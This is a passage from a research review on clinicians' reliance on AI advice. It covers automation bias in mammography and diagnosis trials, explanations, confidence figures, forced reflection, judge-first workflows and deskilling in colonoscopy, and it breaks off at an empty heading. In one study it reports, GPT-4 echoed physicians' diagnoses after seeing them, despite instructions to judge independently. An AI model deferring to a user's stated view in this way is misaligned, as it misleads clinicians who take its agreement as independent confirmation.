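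Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but some preference for matching advice is reasonable. If the worked example above has only two possible answers, the clinician and the tool must agree whenever both are wrong. They then agree on 75 patients and are right about 70 of them, or 93%. A clinician is therefore right to be more confident when the tool agrees with her. She would be wrong to dismiss it when it disagrees, because it is right in 15 of those 25 cases. Health Education England, in its guidance for NHS staff, calls this rejection bias. A psychologist who accepted only advice that matched her own view would have a correction rate of zero, and the tool would make her more confident without making her more accurate.

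Expertise may explain much of the difference between the psychologists and the primary care physicians, two-thirds of whom abandoned their own view when the tool recommended treatment. Ryan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that physicians with less expertise in a task agree with AI advice more often, and family doctors are not specialists in ADHD. The psychologists could also have accepted matching advice more often than contradictory advice and still have often given way when the advice contradicted them.

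### Wrong suggestions and missed cancers

Radiologists' judgements can be checked more reliably, because later tests usually show whether a woman had cancer. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

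| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gap overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the help from right ones. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than tools in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings.

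*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined the real mistakes of a commercial AI product and found errors of omission among its users. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the AI. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

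False alarms had the opposite effect. The AI marked suspicious areas on 14 sets of images from women without cancer, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something without the AI, but only two did with it. The AI gave its marks scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

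Both results mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Some of the fall in sensitivity could therefore come from a general reluctance to recall women when the AI is on, rather than from the AI missing those particular cancers. The difference matters to a manufacturer deciding how readily the tool should raise an alarm.

Neither experiment implies that AI makes breast screening worse overall. Sánchez also reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Its sensitivity was 80.5%, compared with 73.8%, and it correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. Radiologists in Sweden are presumably as easy to mislead as those in Britain, but the AI flags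 many more cancers than it misses, so the gains outweighed the losses. The same happens in the worked example when corrections outnumber lost judgements.

Omission matters for psychologists because many now start from a draft that software wrote. The closest evidence is *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), in which 18 clinicians each spent about eight hours labelling the medical terms in patients' notes. When the software offered a list of possible labels for a term the clinician had picked out, clinicians generally noticed if the list was inadequate and searched for a better label. When the software had already picked out and labelled some of the terms, clinicians corrected wrong labels but added fewer terms of their own, though they believed they were being thorough. Those who were better at the task were no less prone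 to this. The effect may be weaker when psychologists write case formulations, because the work is less dull than labelling and a psychologist who knows her client has more reason to notice a gap.

### Advice from language models

The best-known trial of language models in diagnosis is now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Later trials exist, and some found much larger benefits, although Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis.

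*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. All 58 physicians who completed it had first been trained in AI, including how to use language models. Those who could consult a model scored 71.4% on average, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. Because everyone had the training, the trial cannot show that training made the difference. The physicians without a model also scored far lower than their counterparts in the GPT-4 trial, so the model had much more room to improve scores.

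The model alone still outperformed the physicians who used it, by 11.5 percentage points. They did not use some of its correct advice, and the loss from this grows as models improve. Suppose the tool in the worked example were right about 19 of the 20 patients the clinician misjudged and wrong about only one of the 80 she judged correctly. If she kept the 60% correction rate and 70% resistance rate that had made her better than the old tool, she would end with about 91 patients right, whereas always following the new tool would give 98.

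That argument is strongest for written cases, where the model has the same text as the physician. A psychologist also draws on her client's tone and body language. And since her judgements are hard to score, a service could not easily show that following the tool had become the better choice.

Even physicians trained to evaluate AI output follow incorrect recommendations from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the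 recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, including the three without errors, so if all the harm fell on the other three, the loss there was about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it did not test whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none. It may not be, since physicians without a language model in the earlier Pakistani trial averaged only 42.6%, though the two trials may have used different cases.

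Researchers have also begun to test advice given during the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a system that listened and made suggestions while physicians questioned a simulated patient, and this study too found a sign of over-reliance. Such a system could keep a physician from settling too early on one diagnosis. It could also suggest a diagnosis before she has formed any view, so that she has no first judgement for the advice to correct or wrongly overturn.

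### Taking part of the advice

A clinician may follow only part of the advice she is given. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines this in sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treating sepsis have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used a real model, which compares each patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done, but the advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

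In an experiment in late 2025, 228 US critical care physicians chose treatments for four to six complex cases drawn from real records. Each case had 14 to 16 options, which five specialists had rated. Without advice, physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have given only 31.8%. The gain over no advice could be chance (p = 0.077), and two less direct ways of presenting the advice produced no gain. But physicians clearly avoided most of the harm that poor advice could have done.

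Physicians chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they had not seen it. This is over-reliance, because the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. When the advice was poor, many others seem to have moved to a neighbouring plan, for example by accepting the recommended fluids but changing the drugs. These neighbouring plans were much more likely to be among the best than plans further away. One physician reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me".

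A study that recorded only whether physicians followed the advice would count a plan close to the one advised as a rejection and miss the benefit of the advice. Similarly, a psychologist who reads a suggested diagnosis of depression, disagrees, and goes back to ask about trauma has used the tool well, but a log of accepted and rejected suggestions would record only the disagreement.

The accuracy of a tool used alone is a poor guide to how well a clinician will do with it. The simulated antidepressant tool scored nearly twice as high as the clinicians but did not help them, whereas the sepsis tool did worse than the physicians and may still have helped.

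### Error rates in experiments and in practice

Most of these experiments include far more wrong advice than a clinician would normally meet, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases. This inflates the total harm. In the worked example, a clinician with a resistance rate of 20% loses eight patients if the tool gives her wrong advice on ten, but an average of 0.8 if it gives her wrong advice on one. However, the experiments may understate how often clinicians accept each piece of wrong advice. A clinician who has seen a tool give right advice two hundred times has little reason to check the next recommendation carefully, so she may be more likely to accept an error when errors are rare.

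Frequent errors don't make people reliably reject wrong advice either. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 cases each, with wrong advice in 11 of them. After every case, participants learned whether the advice had been right, and won or lost points accordingly. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. They rated their trust in wrong advice about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, so they had some doubts about it even though they often accepted it. The researchers did not ask for participants' own judgement before showing the advice, so some may have made the same mistakes unaided. Participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody independently checked their qualifications.

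Another weakness of fictional cases is that a clinician's carelessness has no consequences for anyone. Evidence from real clinics is scarce and hard to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians with and without a chatbot's help, and a statistical classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. That is plausible, but the notes would look the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot, and a comparison of averages could easily miss a few patients for whom a physician accepted one of its mistakes.

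People also follow wrong advice from other people. In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues' *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and Sánchez reports that it reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. "Automation bias" may therefore be partly the wrong name for a general weakness in how clinicians take advice when they are unsure. It also means that a fair evaluation of a tool would often compare using it with asking a colleague, who also makes mistakes. But a tool that is wrong about one kind of patient misleads more people than the few who would ask a colleague with the same blind spot, because it gives the same wrong advice in every service that has bought it.

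## Whether explanations and changed workflows improve reliance

A supplier that cannot remove every error from a tool can still try to help clinicians catch those that remain. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, divides such attempts into two groups. Some designers add explanations or confidence figures so that users can judge how reliable the advice is. Others try to make users weigh the evidence themselves, for example by asking for their judgement before showing the advice. Either approach works only if clinicians gain more by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting correct advice.

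### Explanations

Some models are interpretable by construction, meaning that a person can follow the steps from the inputs to the output. Kelly (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, studied one at an online clinic in Denmark that treats depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. The model adds up a patient's answers to each questionnaire, much as a psychologist adds up a depression score, but gives some answers more weight than others. It combines these totals with background information and gives a probability for each of the four treatments. A psychologist can therefore see which questionnaires raised the probability for depression treatment and which lowered it.

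For more complex models, developers usually compute an explanation after the prediction. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to the prediction, and a language model can write out reasons in sentences. Even an explanation that matches what the model computed can persuade a clinician without helping her. Suppose a tool suggests depression and lists the client's poor sleep, lack of energy and weight gain as the reasons. The client does have these symptoms, and they fit depression, but the explanation would not prompt the psychologist to ask about an underactive thyroid, which can cause similar symptoms.

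In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions when the suggestions came with written reasons. Highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people seldom study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

Explanations can help when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. A psychologist can check a quotation from a client's record in seconds, but she more or less has to formulate the case herself to check a paragraph on why childhood explains the client's panic attacks.

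One case in Kelly's study included an explanation that was easy to check. Five psychologists, more than half of the clinic's screening team, tried the model on four invented patients. One patient was afraid of heights but had low scores on the questionnaires the psychologists usually relied on. The explanation showed that the prediction of specific phobia came mainly from his answer to a direct question about phobias, which several of them had overlooked. They could confirm this by looking at the form.

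However, Kelly studied how trust forms and did not test whether the psychologists could catch the model's errors. Within an hour they were willing to trust it for screening without having seen any figures on its accuracy, partly because its results matched their own judgments. One psychologist pointed out that both they and the model might be wrong. They would use the model only to send clear cases on to an interview, not to turn anyone away or make a diagnosis, and they objected that it could not read what patients had written in their own words.

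In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) asked 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics to assess patients with and without a tool that charts each patient's risk over time, shows the factors behind it and writes a recommendation. With the tool, clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy was about the same. The study was too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. If there was none, clinicians became more confident without becoming more accurate, which could lead them to check less.

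### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is supposed to help the clinician decide which advice to check. This works only if the figure is calibrated, meaning that advice shown with 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time.

Suppose a tool suggests diagnoses for 100 patients. It shows 90% confidence for 50 of them and is correct for 45. It shows 60% confidence for the other 50 and is correct for 30. The tool is perfectly calibrated and correct for 75 patients in all. A psychologist who would be correct for 70% of the patients in each group should follow the tool when it shows 90% and her own judgement when it shows 60%. She would then diagnose 45 + 35 = 80 patients correctly, compared with 75 for the tool alone and 70 for her alone. If an overconfident version showed 90% for everyone, she could not tell the two groups apart, and following it throughout would give 75 correct diagnoses.

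A tool that showed 75% for every patient would also be calibrated, but the figure would not help her choose which suggestions to check. Figures that varied between patients would not help much either if the tool's hard cases were also hard for her. If she were right about 85% of the first group and 55% of the second, she would do best to follow the tool every time. Confidence figures are therefore most useful when the clinician has information that the tool lacks, because she is then more likely to do better than the tool on cases where its confidence is low.

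The Danish model also shows how stable each prediction is. The software runs the prediction 100 times, randomly switching off 5% of the network each time, and plots the spread of the results. The psychologists mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but mostly read the plotted shapes correctly. One said that if the shapes for different treatments overlapped too much, the team should review the case. But like the Ontario score, the model learned from clinicians' past decisions, so a calibrated 70% for depression would be the chance that the clinic's psychologists would choose that treatment, not the chance that it is the right one.

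People may also ignore the AI's confidence figure. In an experiment on choosing food, Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low. These participants did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

### Forced reflection

That experiment was mainly meant to test a different remedy. Buçinca and colleagues thought explanations failed because people did not make the effort to use them. They borrowed the cognitive forcing function from medicine, where it is a step that interrupts a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

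The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

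| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection undid a little under half of the harm from wrong advice. It hardly changed the results across all meals, partly because the AI was wrong about only a quarter of them. The averages also imply that when the AI was right, participants did slightly worse with forced reflection (roughly 67% compared with 72%), so some of the extra caution was applied to good advice. Forced reflection could still be worthwhile in a clinic where wrong advice does much more damage than missing the benefit of good advice.

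Participants rated the forced-reflection designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these two differences could be due to chance. The participants who most liked the system they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that lets staff choose their favourite version of a tool may therefore end up with the version with which they catch the fewest AI errors.

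The experiment only partly supports the common claim that forced reflection favours people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share who picked the right ingredient by 21 percentage points among these people and by 17 points among the rest. Only the first group clearly improved at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement.

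Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies in which people saw only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, and full answers to both are easy to check.

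*AI Watchdog* cites the result closest to psychologists' work. In an experiment with 373 participants, three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. One possible reason is that more thought helps only if the case contains something to find, such as the potatoes that the AI overlooked in a meal. A patient's history may not reveal whether he will become violent, even on a second look.

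Similar methods have had mixed results without AI too. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who learned about common thinking errors made fewer mistakes in written cases of possible childhood bipolar disorder. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

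The Ontario psychologist makes her judgement before she sees the advice, while the English therapist makes hers afterwards. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared these two orders in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group consulted it from the start. The other answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI replied with its own diagnoses and a comparison with theirs, and the physicians could then revise their answers.

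Physicians who saw the advice first scored 85% on average. Those who made their own judgment first scored 75% before seeing the advice and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the advice-first group scored about nine percentage points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

This does not show that giving the advice first is safer. The AI scored about 87% by itself, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so any workflow that made physicians follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. The trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. It does show that recording a first judgement lets researchers see when advice makes a physician's answer worse. Among the physicians who judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases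 after they saw the advice and fell in 12. The same count is impossible for the advice-first group, because they recorded no answer before seeing the advice.

When physicians gave their diagnoses first, the AI's analysis seems to have shifted towards them, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. Agreement should therefore reassure a clinician much less when the AI has seen her answer. Newer models may be less prone to this. A supplier can avoid the problem by running the model on the case alone and hiding the result until the clinician has recorded her view.

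Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 gave physicians no clear benefit, and they credit the new workflow for the improvement. The workflow probably helped, but their physicians also had more experience with such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Physicians who judged each case before using the AI may also have benefited from a second look at it.

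### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that "decision support" is the wrong name for most medical AI, because these tools give doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. The tool gives evidence for and against each option the user is considering, instead of recommending an answer and justifying it. For a client who cannot sleep or concentrate, it might list the evidence in her record for and against depression, post-traumatic stress and ADHD. Miller intends this for important decisions that leave time to think.

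Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the idea on 290 members of the British public. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. Some received a recommendation, with or without an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and others received only evidence to explore. Overall accuracy was much the same in every group, but recommendations made people readier to say that the theme was present. Benk and Miller separated this readiness from the ability to tell real themes from false ones with two standard formulas:

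ability: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The threshold c measures how much evidence a person needs before she reports a theme, and a lower c means she needs less. Compared with no AI, a recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone made no clear difference. For example, suppose a psychologist detects 63% of depressed clients and wrongly diagnoses depression in 9% of the others. If her threshold fell by 0.34 and her ability to tell the two groups apart stayed the same, she would detect about 75% of depressed clients and wrongly diagnose about 16% of the others.

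A lower threshold for saying yes can be an improvement. Participants without AI were cautious about saying yes, and a service screening for suicide risk might want its staff to be less cautious. But the service should choose the threshold deliberately, and here it changed as a side effect of the design. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise gives no protection, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, so this may not hold for clinicians.

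Tools can also leave out the recommendation and offer smaller pieces of information. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, tested eight kinds, including unusual features of a case, predicted risks under different treatments and what other clinicians had done. They asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating complex sepsis cases. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw no AI. Mentioning a drug could prompt physicians to consider it whatever the tool displayed about it, so even a list of options can influence them.

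Some cues led physicians to think more carefully. When the tool pointed out another patient's history of heart valve disease, four of the five physicians who saw this looked for further signs, decided that the problem had resolved, and judged that she could tolerate more fluid. Seeing what colleagues had done was less clearly helpful. In four cases, physicians turned against their own plan after seeing that few others had chosen it. This is useful if most clinicians are right, but it can reinforce an error that many of them share. Such a display would have reassured the American psychiatrists who diagnosed schizophrenia too readily fifty years ago.

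*Clinical Reach into the Cognitive Space (CRITiCS)* (Hider, Wright and Needle, 2025) proposes a framework for dividing reasoning between a mental health clinician and a language model. "Reach" means how much influence each has at a given stage. The model has the most when processing records, the two share formulation, and the clinician has the most when choosing and delivering treatment. The clinician also questions the model's formulation, and the model checks for warnings she may have missed, such as one sentence about risk in years of notes.

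Hider and colleagues also want developers to attach confidence measures to these formulations to keep clinicians from trusting them too much. But they acknowledge that hindsight can rarely prove a formulation wrong, which makes such a measure almost impossible to calibrate. It would be more useful for a tool to give its confidence in the facts behind the formulation, such as whether the client has attempted suicide before. The framework is a proposal without test data, and Hider and colleagues leave open how much reach a clinician needs.

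### Time, acceptance and tests with psychologists

| Remedy | Time | Acceptance | Who tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model with confidence plots (Kelly) | No figure | Willing to use it for screening, with conditions | 5 psychologists |
| Interactive explanations (Zhu and colleagues) | No clear difference overall, but senior clinicians slightly slower | Less mental effort | 16 kidney and obstetric clinicians |
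| Forced reflection (Buçinca and colleagues) | 30 seconds' wait in one version | Seemed more complex | 199 members of the public |
| Judging first (Everett and colleagues) | 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 for advice first | 95% would use it in daily work | 70 physicians |
| Evidence only (Benk and Miller) | 48.5 seconds a decision, compared with 28.9 for a recommendation | No figure | 290 members of the public |
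| Reasoning cues (Sivaraman and colleagues) | No figure | More welcome in complex cases than in routine ones | 25 physicians |

Judging first seems to add little time. The extra minute per case could be due to chance, although it grew to a minute and a half when Everett and colleagues excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. Exploring evidence took two-thirds longer than reading a recommendation, which would matter more in a busy service. One of the Danish psychologists said that screening "needs to go fast". Language models may not save enough time elsewhere to make up for the delay. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found no overall difference in time, with uncertainty ranging from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

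Stated preferences are a poor guide to what clinicians will accept. Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk whether they would rather have a friend who tells them what to do or one who questions their ideas, and all but three chose the second. They might answer differently if they had patients waiting.

Of the studies in the table, only Kelly's involved psychologists, and it did not measure how they handled wrong advice. Researchers could test this with expert-rated written cases like those in the antidepressant experiment. In half of the cases, psychologists would record their own judgement before seeing the advice, and in the other half they would see the advice first. Some of the advice would be deliberately wrong.

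## How unaided skill declines, and what has been measured

Unlike the harm from wrong advice, deskilling becomes visible only when clinicians work without the tool, so a good tool can hide it for years. To measure it, researchers need a task that clinicians still sometimes do unaided and whose results can be checked, such as colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. Detection software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

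### Forgetting, attention and search habits

Clinicians can forget how to do a task they no longer practise, which is the most familiar of the mechanisms that Germenis lists. Someone with decades of experience should forget slowly, and the loss should grow the longer an AI tool does the task. If the tool were taken away, the clinician would have to practise again to regain the skill.

Clinicians can also keep a skill but apply it with less care. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors who are used to help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes experiments in mathematics and reading in which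 people gave up sooner and did worse on their own immediately after brief help from AI. Forgetting is unlikely to explain such a quick drop. If the problem is attention, performance should recover soon after people learn that the help will not return.

The third possibility is that the tool changes where clinicians look. In one experiment with colonoscopy videos, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, take this to mean that doctors wait for the software to mark a polyp instead of searching systematically. According to *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, a doctor may not recognise a polyp unless her gaze rests on it for at least a tenth of a second, and a gaze that jumps across the screen can pass over a small one.

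But the same paper links slow eye movements to finding more adenomas. A shorter total eye path could therefore mean that the doctor is looking at fewer places, which is bad, or looking more steadily, which is good.

All three mechanisms lower performance on a day without the tool, so a single measurement then cannot distinguish them, but they differ in what should happen afterwards.

| Cause | Days without the tool, while it is in regular use | Soon after permanent removal | After months of unaided work |
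|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Worse, if unaided work has become rare | Still worse | Better, with enough practice |
| Less attention | Worse | Back to normal quickly | Normal |
| Changed search habits | Worse, mainly for small growths | Still worse | Better, if the old habits return |

Aviation researchers have studied the problem for longer. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", among them that machines meant to help operators can weaken the abilities operators need when the machines fail. A 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual skills, but the cognitive skills of keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next faded more. Their minds also wandered more, which is a problem of attention rather than forgetting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai,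 Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats this study as the best template for medicine.

Manual skills may not be entirely safe from decline. Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and two colleagues cite research from 2016 as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying as well. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the crash of Air France flight 447 as an example of skill degradation. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its automatic system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew. However, the accident report that the paper quotes lists "the absence of any training" in manual handling at high altitude, which suggests that the pilots had never properly learned this skill.

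If the 2014 finding carries over to medicine, an endoscopist would keep the ability to steer the camera longer than the ability to decide where to look and interpret what she sees. A psychologist's diagnostic work consists almost entirely of this kind of judgment.

### The Polish study

Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after four Polish centres introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could study unaided colonoscopies by doctors who had become used to working with AI. The comparison covered roughly three months on either side of the introduction, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

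The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. On days with the software, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734).

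Forgetting is the least likely explanation. These doctors kept doing unaided colonoscopies throughout, and the 648 in the later period are not many fewer than the 795 in the earlier one. A doctor with 28 years of experience seems unlikely to forget how to spot a polyp in three months while still looking for polyps unaided on many working days. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raises the same doubt in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

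Other measures in the study changed less clearly. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance. Advanced adenomas, which are larger or look more dangerous under the microscope, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Margondai and colleagues find these results hard to reconcile with real skill loss. That seems too strong for the total number of adenomas, which fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate. The total varies more from patient to patient, so chance is harder to rule out in a study of this size. The steady figure for advanced adenomas is more informative, but it would also fit a change in search habits, since a doctor who scans less thoroughly will miss small growths before large ones.

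The most common objection is that the doctors were busier. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. Budzyń and colleagues attribute this mainly to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani points out that tired or hurried doctors could have found fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to AI.

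It is unclear how much busier they were. The study counted diagnostic colonoscopies, and the extra ones took up time previously used for screening, so total workload may have risen by much less than 74%. The baseline counts at the four centres were also 197, 198, 199 and 201, which is closer than would usually happen if each centre had counted every eligible patient for three months. If the researchers instead collected about 200 patients from each, the counts would be a poor measure of workload.

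The change in patients may matter more than fatigue. Patients from a waiting list may differ from those seen earlier in ways that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of them. Results from the days when doctors used AI add to this suspicion. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. A similar rise from 28.4% would give 34%, but the Polish doctors reached only 25.3% with the software. Something seems to have lowered detection on those days too. Loss of *unaided* skill is not an obvious explanation, but it is possible, because the software cannot mark a polyp if the doctor never points the camera at it.

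Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors who inspect the bowel for longer tend to find more, so these times could have shown whether they were rushing.

The fall was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's fall could be chance. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It could also mean that the endoscopists who are best at detection have more skill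 to lose. With so few doctors, a local change at one centre could have had a large effect on the overall result.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), writing in the journal under the same title as the study, think "skill reallocation" is a better description than deskilling. When software takes over part of a task, they argue, doctors turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This would be a good trade if the other parts improved. But the Polish study did not measure them, so it cannot show, as they claim, that reallocation is already happening.

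### The Norwegian trial

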